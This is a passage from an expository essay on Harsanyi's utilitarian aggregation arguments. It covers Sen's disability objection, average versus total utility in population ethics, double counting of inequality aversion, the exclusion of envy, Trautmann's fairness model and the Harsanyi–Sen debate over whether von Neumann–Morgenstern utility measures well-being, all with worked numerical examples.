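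Another difficulty is that the square roots describe choices among gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose a separate measure of well-being rose in direct proportion to income. Mean well-being would then be higher in P than in Q, so a utilitarian who averaged well-being would prefer P, while Harsanyi's observer would be indifferent. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, prove a general version of this point. They assume a measure of well-being that is fully comparable between people and doesn't depend on gambles. The equal-chance argument then shows that the observer adds up some increasing function of each person's well-being, whose curve reflects attitudes to risk. It doesn't show that this function is a straight line, which utilitarianism requires.

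Getting the utilitarian sum requires restricting the information that the observer may use. Her ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's well-being by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. A sum of square roots does not meet this condition. If well-being equals income in thousands of dollars and we add 21 to everyone's figure, P, which had tied with Q, now scores about 23.5 to Q's 22.6. However, Blackorby and colleagues find no persuasive reason to impose the restriction when fuller information is available. They conclude that Harsanyi gave good arguments for an additive formula, but not for utilitarianism in particular.

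### When one person gets less from the same income

Now suppose Cal has a disability that halves the utility he gets from any income. His utility falls from 2 to 1 in P and from 6 to 3 in Q. The mean is then 5.67 in P and 5 in Q, so P, where Cal has only $4,000, ranks higher under the rule. Moving from P to Q still lowers Ann's utility by 4, but it now raises Cal's by only 2.

The effect is just as clear when there is a fixed income to divide. The table shows three ways to divide $108,000.

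| Division | Incomes of Ann, Bob and Cal | Utilities | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 36, 36, 36 | 6, 6, 3 | 5.00 |
| Highest mean | 48, 48, 12 | 6.93, 6.93, 1.73 | 5.20 |
| Equal utilities | 18, 18, 72 | 4.24, 4.24, 4.24 | 4.24 |

The rule gives Cal a quarter of what it gives each of the others. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, argued against utilitarianism with a similar case, comparing a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. The disabled person gets less utility from the same income, and under the rule he also receives less income. The rule makes the last dollar equally useful to everyone. This also makes people equally well off, but only when they have the same utility function, and Sen called that result "egalitarianism by serendipity".

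Sen recognized that a disability can make someone worse off without making additional income less useful to him. If Cal's condition simply lowered his utility by 3 at every income, an extra dollar would do as much for him as before, and the rule would divide the $108,000 equally. If he had to spend the first $20,000 on equipment and got the usual utility from the rest, the rule would give him about $49,300 and the others about $29,300 each. The example therefore applies only to people for whom additional income does less good at the relevant level, and Sen's point is that disabled people may be among them.

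The example also requires utility to measure how much good income does for someone. If we doubled Cal's numbers because we thought his needs deserved priority, equal incomes would have the highest average utility, but only because we had already built that priority into the numbers. Relative utilitarianism, which puts everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, would have the same effect here.

In 1973 Sen proposed an axiom implying that the worse-off person must always get more, but by 1979 he considered it stronger than he needed to reject utilitarianism. It is enough to hold that Cal's low total utility should have some weight alongside the usefulness of an extra dollar, because the mean gives that total no weight.

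A defender of Harsanyi's theory could reply with a case in which Ann doesn't know whether she will become disabled, and can decide now how much money she will have in each case. If money would do only half as much for her when disabled, she maximises her expected utility by setting less aside for that case. The observer chooses incomes for the three places in society in the same way. As Sen reports, Harsanyi also held that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between different people's equally urgent needs. When the incomes are 48, 48 and 12, another $1,000 would add about 0.07 to anyone's utility, so taking $1,000 from Ann and giving it to Cal would mean counting his need for more than hers.

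Sen answers that we could give people's interests equal weight either by making an extra dollar equally useful to everyone or by serving everyone's interests equally well overall. These coincide for identical people but conflict for people like Ann and Cal, and we can't choose between them just by requiring equal weight. He also doubts that a prudent choice under imagined uncertainty is an adequate basis for moral judgements in real life, which is the more serious challenge to Harsanyi. When Ann plans for her own future, the extra money she would have if she is not disabled compensates her for having little if she is. Cal gets no such compensation, because the extra money goes to Ann and Bob.

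### The mean and the sum when the population changes

For a fixed population, the total is the mean multiplied by a constant, so both rank every pair of situations the same way. P and Q tie with a total of 18 and a mean of 6. Harsanyi therefore regarded the choice between total and mean as important only for population policy, where the two can give different rankings.

Suppose a fourth person, Fay, joined arrangement Q with an income of $16,000 and a utility of 4, without affecting Ann, Bob or Cal. The total would rise from 18 to 22, but the mean would fall from 6 to 5.5. It is therefore better if Fay exists when judged by the total, but worse when judged by the mean, even if her life is good.

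Harsanyi preferred the mean and wrote in a footnote that it gives "incomparably superior results" in such cases. We can see the mean's appeal by dividing a fixed income of $108,000 equally among more and more people with the same square-root utility.

| People | Income each | Utility each (the mean) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108,000 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | $36,000 | 6 | 18 |
| 12 | $9,000 | 3 | 36 |
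| 108 | $1,000 | 1 | 108 |
| 10,800 | $10 | 0.1 | 1,080 |

The total keeps growing as everyone gets poorer. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, the sum ranks some much larger population higher, although its members' lives are barely worth living. The mean avoids this, but in the table it favours a single person who has everything. (In reality, of course, total income depends on how many people there are to produce it.)

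The totals in the table also depend on the assumption that a life with a utility of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If a life on an income of $9,000 were neutral instead, we would subtract 3 from everyone's utility. The total would then be 9 for three people and 0 for twelve, and three would be the best population size. The choice of zero never affects the ranking by the mean, because subtracting 3 from everyone lowers every mean by 3. This is an advantage for Harsanyi, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction doesn't determine where the zero is.

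Harsanyi noted that only the equal-chance argument favours the mean over the sum, and that the axioms of the aggregation theorem are compatible with either. The observer arrives at the mean because she is certain to be somebody in whichever society she chooses. She has a one-in-three chance of each place without Fay and a one-in-four chance with Fay. But we could instead give her an equal chance of being each of the four *possible* people, with a utility of 0 if she is Fay and Fay is never born. She would then expect 18/4 = 4.5 without Fay and 22/4 = 5.5 with Fay, so she would prefer the society with Fay, which also has the larger sum.

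Harsanyi's moral reason for equal chances is that everyone's interests should have the same weight. This doesn't settle which set-up is right, because it leaves open whether someone who exists in only one of the options has an interest in existing. The derivation also needs more than a common unit once the population can change. Fay's starting point bi appears in only one of the two means, so it no longer cancels, and the observer must be able to compare how well off Fay would be with how well off the others are.

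The main objection to the mean is that it makes the value of adding someone depend on people the addition doesn't affect. Suppose three ancient Egyptians also count. If each of them had a utility of 1, adding Fay raises the mean from 3.5 to about 3.57. If each had a utility of 8, adding her lowers it from 7 to about 6.57. A couple deciding whether to have a child would therefore have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite a 1981 discussion of it by Jeff McMahan.

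They connect it with Fleming's condition that only the people affected by a choice should determine which option is better. Fleming defended the condition partly because it lets us disregard our ignorance about people we can't affect, such as present-day Martians or people in the far future. The mean satisfies the condition while the population is fixed. When the condition is extended in a natural way to cover added people, the sum satisfies it but the mean doesn't. Harsanyi's separability argument, extended in this way, therefore supports the sum over the mean, which he preferred. A defender of the mean could leave the dead out of the average, but the couple would still need to know how people are doing in distant countries and how people will do centuries from now.

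Adding a life of suffering can even raise the mean. Suppose three people live in misery, each with a utility of −10, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad. Adding a fourth person with a utility of −8, without affecting the others, raises the mean from −10 to −9.5. The world has improved by this measure, although the new life is terrible and nobody benefits from it. Harsanyi could block this result by adding a rule against creating lives that are bad for those who live them, but that rule would require a zero point, which averaging otherwise doesn't need.

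## Counting the dislike of inequality only once

The plain average has no term for equality, but it still favours equal incomes. In the example of Ann, Bob and Cal, arrangement P has $32,000 more income than arrangement Q, where everyone earns the same, yet the average ranks the two equally. Anyone who wants to add a bonus for equality therefore has to show that the bonus reflects something the utilities leave out.

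### Three ways equality already affects the average

One reason to dislike income inequality is that income has diminishing marginal utility. This argument is much older than Harsanyi. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes how Bentham and the utilitarians inferred from diminishing marginal utility that a dollar is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and that income should therefore be redistributed.

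People's aversion to risk also favours equality, because an observer who might be anyone would accept a lower average income to avoid ending up in Cal's place. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the same curve represents both this caution and the diminishing value of money. Critics, including Rawls, objected that such a scale merely records people's attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied, in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, that those attitudes can be explained by how much the outcomes matter to people. Suppose Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is just 200 times the price, but the purchase makes sense only if winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. Perhaps he badly needs a car and can't otherwise pay the deposit, while losing $5 would not threaten his food or rent.

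On this account, someone refuses an even bet of $10,000 because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would help. Risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility are then the same fact, and the average already reflects it. Some people may also dislike gambling for its own sake, as Harsanyi's critics argue. That dislike would make their utility scales curve more sharply, so the average would already favour equality more than the importance of money justifies. The objection therefore gives no reason to add extra weight for equality in their case.

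Finally, people have feelings about the gap itself. In a footnote to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi explains that he wrote about the distribution of utility instead of income because someone's utility can depend on other people's incomes through "external economies and diseconomies of consumption", the good and bad effects of one person's consumption on others. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi and Fleming both stressed that a change can affect someone whose own income stays the same, if relative income matters to well-being. So if Cal suffers from seeing Ann's wealth, or Cal's poverty troubles Ann, that person's utility is already lower before anyone calculates the average.

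Harsanyi made these three points in different works, so an argument that combines them is a reconstruction. A later version, in an online essay about what goals to give an artificial intelligence, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, holds that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their utilities already include this aversion. That claim is too strong, since the 1955 footnote allows for people who mind inequality for reasons unrelated to risk.

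### Deducting the same dislike twice

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal all dislike the gap in P, and each loses 0.5 units of utility because of it. Their utilities fall from 10, 6 and 2 to 9.5, 5.5 and 1.5, and the mean falls from 6 to 5.5. Q has no gap and keeps its mean of 6, so it now ranks above P.

P is still better than R, a poorer equal arrangement in which each person earns about $27,600 and has a utility of 5.25. But if an adviser deducts another 0.5 from P's score on the grounds that people dislike inequality, P falls to 5.0 and ranks below R. The table shows how the deductions change the equal income that would be as good as P.

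| Deduction from P | Score of P | Equal income exactly as good | Total income given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | $36,000 | $32,000 |
| 0.5 for the dislike | 5.5 | $30,250 | $49,250 |
| 0.5 for the dislike, twice | 5.0 | $25,000 | $65,000 |

Deducting the second 0.5 is a mistake because nobody in P loses it. Suppose a lottery will decide who gets which place in P, and the gap will bother everyone as much as before. Each person then expects 5.5 from P, after allowing for the dislike, and 5.25 from R, so all three prefer P. By deducting another 0.5 from P, the adviser would choose R and overrule them because of a feeling they have already taken into account.

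The adviser can make the same mistake with risk. Setting aside the dislike of inequality, suppose the adviser takes the square root of everyone's utility before averaging, because people are risk averse. P is then only as good as an equal income of about $30,100, so the adviser prefers $31,000 each to P. But Ann, Bob and Cal would each choose an equal chance of each income in P over a certain $31,000, because the chance has an expected utility of 6 and the certain income has a utility of about 5.6. The adviser is more cautious on their behalf than any of them would be.

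### When an extra weighting is a separate judgement

Someone else might deduct the same 0.5 without making a mistake. Write d for the average loss people suffer from disliking the gap, and k for the further deduction:

Score of P = 6 − d − k

If someone applies k because people dislike the gap, then k counts d again. We can check by asking whether they would still make the deduction if nobody minded the gap, so that d was zero. An adviser who only cares about people's feelings would then set k at zero too. Someone who keeps it at 0.5 thinks that inequality is bad even when it bothers nobody, which is a separate moral judgement. The curved social welfare functions in Boadway and Bruce's textbook express this kind of judgement, since they treat unequal utilities as undesirable in themselves. Someone can also have both reasons. If they would deduct 0.2 in a society where nobody minded the gap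 and 0.5 in one where everybody did, 0.2 of the deduction is a separate judgement and 0.3 is double counting.

Harsanyi can't answer the separate judgement by accusing its supporters of double counting, so he has to rely on the individualism postulate. The essay on artificial intelligence also relies on it when it warns that an equality term may lead to a choice that everyone opposes, as a deduction of 0.5 for unfairness would in the lottery for places in P. An egalitarian can accept this consequence without counting anything twice.

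Whether a deduction counts something twice also depends on how the utilities were estimated. Suppose an economist estimated them from people's choices among gambles over their own incomes, with other people's incomes held fixed. These utilities don't include any reaction to a gap between incomes, so deducting 0.5 for it corrects an omission.

The same is true of risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two people who have 5 units of well-being each with two who have 10 and 0. The totals are equal, but the sum of the square roots is about 4.5 in the equal case and 3.2 in the unequal one. If the units measure well-being without reference to gambles, taking square roots introduces caution about risk. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already include that caution, so anyone who takes their square roots needs another reason, such as the view that gains matter more when they go to people who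 are worse off.

### Mistaken and spurious preferences

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a paper from the 1990s, Harsanyi restated his distinction between manifest and true preferences as one between actual and informed preferences. For example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, but B would do nothing for him and medicine A would cure him. His informed preference is for A, and that preference should count toward his utility.

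Feelings about inequality can rest on mistakes too. Suppose Cal resents Ann's income because he thinks she bribed officials to get it. If she didn't, and learning this would end his resentment, the resentment should not lower his utility in the calculation. Harsanyi also set aside what he called spurious preferences. His examples were compulsive hand-washing and tastes people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. Someone who professes outrage at inequality only because his friends do would have a spurious preference in this sense.

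Correcting for ignorance can also add losses that nobody feels. Harsanyi argued that people want real love, respect and success, and would not want to live in a fool's paradise even if they couldn't tell the difference. Suppose Ann keeps her wealth secret, so Cal is content, but he would object to the gap if he knew. His informed preference is against P, so P's score falls even though nobody is upset.

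We can't easily know how large such a loss is because, as Harsanyi acknowledged, informed preferences are theoretical constructs that we can't observe directly. His discussion of drug addiction shows what evidence he would accept. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, his informed preference is to quit even if he keeps taking it. By analogy, a man who is ashamed of his envy and tries to overcome it doesn't have an informed preference for his neighbour's ruin. But some people see nothing wrong with their envy however carefully they think about it, so Harsanyi needed a further rule to exclude such envy.

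### Envy, malice and distress at injustice

In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from social utility even when they are a person's true preferences, because he thought our obligations to others rest on goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, he argued, can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The envious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count towards social utility. Harsanyi noted that the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view.

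Excluding envy can change which arrangement is best. An equal income of $33,000 each gives an average utility of about 5.7. If the dislike of the gap counts, P averages 5.5, so the equal income is better. If that dislike is envy and we exclude it, P averages 6 and is better. Suppose again that a lottery will decide who gets which place in P. All three people prefer the equal income when their own envy is counted, but society would choose P. Harsanyi's exclusion can therefore override a unanimous preference, as the egalitarian's deduction can.

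Harsanyi could reply that the individualism postulate applies only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion. He could also say that he only ignores some people's bad reasons, while the egalitarian adds a reason that none of them has. This is a real difference, but the postulate then requires society to follow what everyone would want after a moral correction, rather than what everyone actually wants. Harsanyi has to defend that correction on moral grounds.

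Sen and Williams discuss a similar case in their introduction. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. We may think his wish about his own reading deserves more weight, even though it is weaker. They point out that if we think this, we may still hold that only what people desire matters, but we no longer measure how much it matters by the strength of the desire. We have then given up welfarism, the view that only people's welfare determines how good a situation is, and therefore utilitarianism too. They ask how far one can redefine "utility" to avoid such problems and still call it "utility". By their standard, Harsanyi departs from utilitarianism when he excludes envy, because he then needs to know why people want things as well as how much they want them.

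Envy and distress at injustice are both reactions to how other people are doing, so it is not obvious that one can exclude envy and still count the distress. Suppose a fire destroys $64,000 of Ann's income and nobody gains. Someone who envied Ann would be pleased, but someone who felt sorry for Cal would not, because Cal is no better off. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill therefore justifies treating envy and sympathy differently.

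Excluding antisocial feelings works less well for a sense of injustice. Bob may be distressed because Ann has more than she deserves, and the fire would relieve his distress even though he bears her no ill will. Harsanyi lists resentment as an antisocial feeling, but people ordinarily feel it when someone cheats them. If Cal is poor because Ann has withheld his wages, his resentment isn't malice. To distinguish it from envy, we have to know whether she wronged him, so we need some account of justice before we can calculate the utilities we were going to use to judge which arrangement is best.

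Harsanyi was aware of the problem. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward, but he left the matter for another occasion.

We could try to break the circle with Harsanyi's own rule utilitarianism, which judges moral rules by their effects on social utility. We would first set resentment aside and work out which rules about wages and property have the best results, and then count people's distress when someone breaks those rules. Cal's resentment at losing his wages would count, but Bob's distress at an inequality that breaks none of the rules would not, so an egalitarian would get little from this solution.

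Bob's view that P is unjust may not belong in his utility at all. If moral verdicts counted towards personal utilities, the ranking of P would depend partly on how many people already had a view about how to rank it. Harsanyi distinguished personal from moral preferences, but in a 1955 footnote he classed what Arrow called an individual's "values" as personal, and these include ethical considerations. One could count the sleep Bob loses over P but not his verdict that it is unjust. Harsanyi's theory doesn't limit utility to feelings, though, so he would need some other reason to exclude the verdict.

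### Ng's objection to counting concern for others

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng does draw a distinction of this kind in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). He describes himself as a follower of Harsanyi who has become "more Catholic than the Pope". He accepts Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, but argues that the same reasons justify going further, from informed preferences to happiness.

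Ng separates two ways of caring about other people. In the "minding effect", seeing others happy or helping them to be happy makes a person happier. In the "concerning effect", a person wants others to do well even though it doesn't affect his own happiness. Ng would count the minding effect and exclude the concerning effect, because including pure concern for someone's welfare counts that welfare several times.

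The move from P to Q shows how. If we leave aside any dislike of the gap, P and Q tie, because Ann loses 4 units and Cal gains 4. Now suppose Bob cares about Cal, and his preferences treat each unit Cal gains as worth a quarter of a unit to himself, although he feels no happier. If we count this concern, Bob gains 1 unit and Q ranks higher. If Bob cares about Ann instead, he loses 1 unit and P ranks higher. The ranking depends only on whom Bob is fond of, since Ann's and Cal's lives are the same in both cases.

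This is a serious problem for Harsanyi, who himself noted that people's personal preferences give extra weight to family and friends. If the concern of family and friends counts, someone with many well-wishers has more influence on the average than someone who is alone, even though every utility has the same weight of 1/n. Harsanyi wanted moral judgements to give equal weight to people's interests, but the formula then gives equal weight only to their preferences.

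In the paper Ng was answering, Harsanyi had defended counting altruistic preferences. He argued that if people acted only for their own happiness, parents would make sacrifices for their children mainly to feel good themselves, which is absurd. He is right about the parents' motives, but this doesn't show that parents are better off when they achieve what they aim at. Ng can agree that they act for the child's sake and still count the child's happiness only once.

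But the counting argument doesn't establish that happiness is all that matters, because it applies only to preferences about other people's welfare. One could leave those out and still count Bob's wish to accomplish something worthwhile, rather than just believe that he has. Ng also argues for happiness because he thinks that even informed people have irrational tendencies, such as caring too little about their future welfare or pursuing biological fitness even when this reduces their welfare. He accepts, though, that maximising preferences may be the best policy in most practical cases.

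The two theories differ about several reactions to the gap in P:

| Reaction | Harsanyi's informed preferences | Happiness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cal's poverty makes Ann sad | Counts | Counts |
| Ann wants Cal to have more but feels no worse | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Envy makes Cal miserable | Doesn't count | Counts, unless a further rule excludes it |
| Cal doesn't know about the gap but would object to it as unjust | Counts, if the objection is legitimate | Doesn't count |

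### Making all-inclusive utility testable

If utilities can include any reaction to how other people fare, a defender of the average can explain away almost any counterexample. When a critic describes an unequal outcome that seems worse than an equal one with the same total, the defender can say that the critic left some distress out of the utilities. Trautmann (2008), in *Individual fairness in Harsanyi's utilitarianism*, calls utilities that include all comparisons between people "all-inclusive" and objects that they make utilitarianism unfalsifiable unless someone specifies them in advance.

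He illustrates this with two ways of allocating benefits between two people. One always gives them equal utilities. The other always gives one of them more, with even odds on who it will be. The expected totals are the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Now suppose the odds in the unequal procedure change to 25 and 75 per cent. If the two people care only about their own results, the utilitarian is still indifferent. But if their utilities also depend on the difference between what each can expect, the new odds change those utilities, and the utilitarian may now prefer one procedure. So we can't predict whether the utilitarian will be indifferent at the new odds just from knowing that he was indifferent at the original ones.

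Trautmann's remedy is to build the utilities in two stages. First, we measure how much each person values their own outcomes, such as income or health, using gambles that involve no comparison with others. Then we put these self-interested utilities into an explicit model of how people react to inequality. We add up the results only after both stages.

For the second stage, he uses a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If u is a person's self-interested utility, their all-inclusive utility is

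U = u − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages include all the other people. In the average of how far others are ahead, anyone who isn't ahead counts as zero, and in the average of how far others are behind, anyone who isn't behind counts as zero. α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. In the model, β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. Trautmann reports that models of this type successfully predict behaviour in experiments, and that we can estimate both numbers from people's choices.

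In P, Ann is 4 ahead of Bob and 8 ahead of Cal, an average of 6. Bob is 4 behind Ann and 4 ahead of Cal. Cal is behind the other two by an average of 6. Suppose α is 0.125 and β is 0.0625 for everyone.

| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested utility | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss from being behind | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Loss from being ahead | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.17 |
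| All-inclusive utility | 9.625 | 5.625 | 1.25 | 5.5 |

The mean loss is again 0.5, but now the same numbers must also apply to other distributions. If the three incomes were $64,000, $36,000 and $16,000, the self-interested utilities would be 8, 6 and 4. The gaps would be half as large, so the mean loss would be 0.25 and the mean utility would be 6 − 0.25 = 5.75. The theory therefore ranks this distribution above an equal income of $32,000, which has a utility of about 5.66. If a planner with the same information chose the equal income, we could conclude that the planner wasn't maximizing average utility, and nobody could defend the theory by adding more distress to the utilities.

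Trautmann prefers this approach over changing the social welfare function. He asks whose preferences a fairness term for the whole society would represent if nobody in that society cares about fairness. Harsanyi would have agreed with this objection, but someone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself will answer that the term isn't meant to represent anyone's preferences.

The model also requires more information than the plain average. To say that Ann is ahead of Cal by 8, we have to compare their levels of utility, while the average for a fixed population requires comparing only gains and losses.

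Although the model measures how strongly people react to inequality, it doesn't show why. Cal's loss from being behind could come from envy or from distress at an injustice. If we treat all losses from being behind as envy and exclude them, the mean in P is 5.83, and P beats an equal income of $33,000. If we include them, the mean is 5.5, and P loses. Trautmann's remedy makes the theory's predictions testable, but a follower of Harsanyi still has to decide on moral grounds which reactions should count.

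### Harsanyi on redistribution

In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi (1985) valued economic equality only for its effects, so he favoured moderate redistribution that preserves people's incentives to be productive and to excel. He considered justice and fairness important but thought they must sometimes give way to other social values.

Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism helps explain why he stopped at moderate redistribution. If the government equalised incomes once, without warning and without waste, average utility would rise and people might go on working as before. But people would expect a standing rule to equalise incomes, and so would have less reason to earn. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that the main advantage of judging rules instead of single acts is that it takes such effects on expectations and incentives into account.

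Suppose a government taxes all earnings in P at a flat rate and divides the revenue equally. At a rate of 25 per cent, everyone earns 6.25 per cent less than before, and at 50 per cent, everyone earns 25 per cent less. The last column subtracts the losses from being ahead or behind, using the same values of α and β as before. (The table ignores any benefit from having more free time.)

| Tax rate | Final incomes of Ann, Bob and Cal (thousands) | Total | Mean utility | Mean with dislike of the gaps |
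|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100, 36, 4 | 140 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| 25% | 81.25, 36.25, 13.75 | 131.25 | 6.25 | 5.92 |
| 50% | 55, 31, 19 | 105 | 5.78 | 5.59 |

The 25 per cent tax is the best of the three whether or not we count the dislike of the gaps. It more than triples Cal's income and costs society only $8,750 in total. The 50 per cent tax gives Cal even more, but it costs so much income that it is worse than no tax if we don't count the dislike. If we do, it is slightly better than no tax, because it greatly reduces the gaps.

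## Deciding whether the worse off should get extra weight

Harsanyi called his conclusion utilitarian because he took a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the measure of that person's well-being. In 1976 Sen objected that nothing in Harsanyi's theorems supports using that measure. If Sen was right, someone can accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still give extra weight to the worse off.

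### The gap between utility and well-being

Scales other than a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale can also match a person's ranking of prospects. If all of Ann's utilities are positive, squaring the number for each prospect preserves the order, but we can no longer find a prospect's number by averaging the numbers of its outcomes. Sen saw no reason why Ann's well-being could not follow the squared scale. He agreed that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers help predict choices under uncertainty, but he thought people could talk about welfare without meaning those numbers. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, turned Sen's informal remarks into a formal argument.

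In the example of Ann and Bob, suppose the numbers in situations X and Y measure well-being, and their choices among gambles fit a utility equal to the square root of well-being.

| | Ann | Bob | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being in X | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Utility in X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Well-being in Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Utility in Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A utilitarian prefers X, which has the higher average well-being. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between X and Y, although she meets all of his requirements. If we move from X to Y, Ann loses 5 units of well-being and Bob gains only 3, but the observer treats the loss and the gain as equal because Bob starts from a lower level.

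Her ranking is prioritarian, meaning that it gives a gain in well-being more weight the worse off the person who receives it. Parfit named and popularized the view. A prioritarian cares about how badly off Bob is, not about how far he is behind Ann, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. For a prioritarian, a disaster that harmed Ann and helped nobody would not be an improvement in any respect. The view also satisfies Fleming's condition, because each person's well-being contributes to the total separately from everyone else's.

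Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude from such cases that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem links the right attitude to risk within a life with the right attitude to inequality between lives. The theorem supports utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being and prioritarianism if they should be cautious, but it doesn't determine which attitude is right.

The economist John Roemer made a similar criticism in the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, with an example in which the observer is less egalitarian than a utilitarian would be. When Alicia receives a sum of money for certain, her welfare is its square root. When she faces a lottery, her welfare is the square root of the average prize. An even chance of $100 or nothing therefore gives her a welfare of about 7.1, although the same prizes received for certain would give her 10 and 0, an average of 5.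 Roemer suggests that Alicia is usually in low spirits and that gambling cheers her up.

Alicia cares only about her welfare and always prefers the lottery with the higher average prize, so her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the amount of money she receives. Bogdan is exactly like her, and they agree that a unit of welfare is worth the same to each. An observer who gives them equal weight must rank divisions of money by the total, so he prefers $100 for Alicia and nothing for Bogdan to $36 each. But average welfare is 5 in the unequal division and 6 in the equal one. Roemer concludes that Harsanyi was "confusing a mathematical sum of vNM utilities with the substantive view of utilitarianism".

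Alicia's excitement weakens the example. A defender of Harsanyi can say that winning nothing after an exciting gamble is a different outcome from getting nothing without gambling, because a full description of an outcome includes everything that affects well-being. Alicia's utility would then depend on more than the money. This reply doesn't work for Ann and Bob, who get no thrill from gambling and are just cautious about their own well-being.

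### Testing the lottery ticket

Harsanyi's published replies to Sen did not answer the objection directly. In one, he complained that Sen accepted the utilitarian arithmetic but refused to call the numbers welfare, a move he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His more substantial answer is the argument about the $5 lottery ticket, which he thought worth buying only if winning matters at least 1,000 times as much as the stake.

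In his 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi used the same reasoning to defend giving some people high priority for a university education partly because they want it very badly. They show how much they want it by being willing to take considerable personal and financial risks for it.

Suppose Gita and Hugo both want the last place at a university. Each could instead stake their savings on a gamble that would pay for an education elsewhere. We give losing the savings a utility of 0 and getting the education a utility of 1, and assume that each outcome matters as much to Gita as to Hugo. Gita would take the gamble if the chance of success were at least 40 per cent, but Hugo would need at least 80 per cent. Their present positions therefore have utilities of 0.4 and 0.8. The place would raise Gita's utility by 0.6 and Hugo's by 0.2, so giving it to Gita produces the higher average utility.

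Harsanyi's explanation may be correct, since Hugo may like his present job and Gita may hate hers. But suppose they dislike their jobs equally, would work the same extra hours to get the place, and expect the same satisfaction from it. Then Gita just seems bolder, which is a poor reason to give her the place. Harsanyi would have to say that the other evidence is misleading and that her choice reveals a stronger need.

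The argument about the ticket has the same weakness. A purchase shows how important the prize is only if the buyer weighs each possible result by multiplying its importance by its probability. Sen asked why we should assume this. A person who enjoys long shots, or is less cautious than others, might buy the ticket even if winning mattered only 600 times as much as the stake.

A measure of well-being that doesn't use gambles would help to settle the matter, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several. For example, health economists sometimes ask people to trade years of life against quality of life. Suppose Ann judges that four years with a chronic illness are as good as one year in full health. On a scale where a neutral state scores 0 and full health scores 1, a year with the illness then scores 0.25. Suppose she is also indifferent between a year with the illness and a gamble with equal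 chances of a healthy year and a neutral year. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for a year with the illness is then 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

This looks like the gap Sen had in mind, but the method assumes that well-being adds up over time. If four years of any kind are worth only twice as much as one, a year with the illness should score 0.5, and the two measures agree. Other methods have similar difficulties. Counting the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure assumes that only pleasure matters and that every such increase matters equally. One could add up separate goods such as pleasure and achievement, but achievement may be worth more to someone who enjoys it.

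In the most general method, people compare changes directly. If moving from a neutral life to a middling one is as good as moving from the middling one to a good one, the middling life is halfway between the other two. Adler favours this method, which requires few assumptions about what well-being consists of. But it works only if people can make such comparisons without thinking of gambles, which Harsanyi's defenders doubt.

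### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi's argument reaches utilitarianism only with a further premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being. If we can also compare different people's well-being and everyone counts equally, the sum of utilities ranks situations the same way as the sum of well-being.

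The hypothesis seems implausible at first. It implies that for someone with a well-being of 10, an even chance of 20 or 0 is as good as staying at 10. If the higher result were 20.1, the gamble would be better for her. Many people would refuse to risk a good life on these terms, and they don't seem to be making a mistake about what is good for them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. Their version of Harsanyi's theorem, combined with impartiality, requires everyone's utility to depend on well-being in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be correct for everybody. Neutrality is a natural candidate because it is symmetrical, whereas it would be hard to explain why everyone should have exactly the caution implied by a square-root utility function. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the requirement that everyone share one attitude as incredible.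 A critic could treat it as a reason to doubt one of the premises, since people seem entitled to differ about risks to their own lives.

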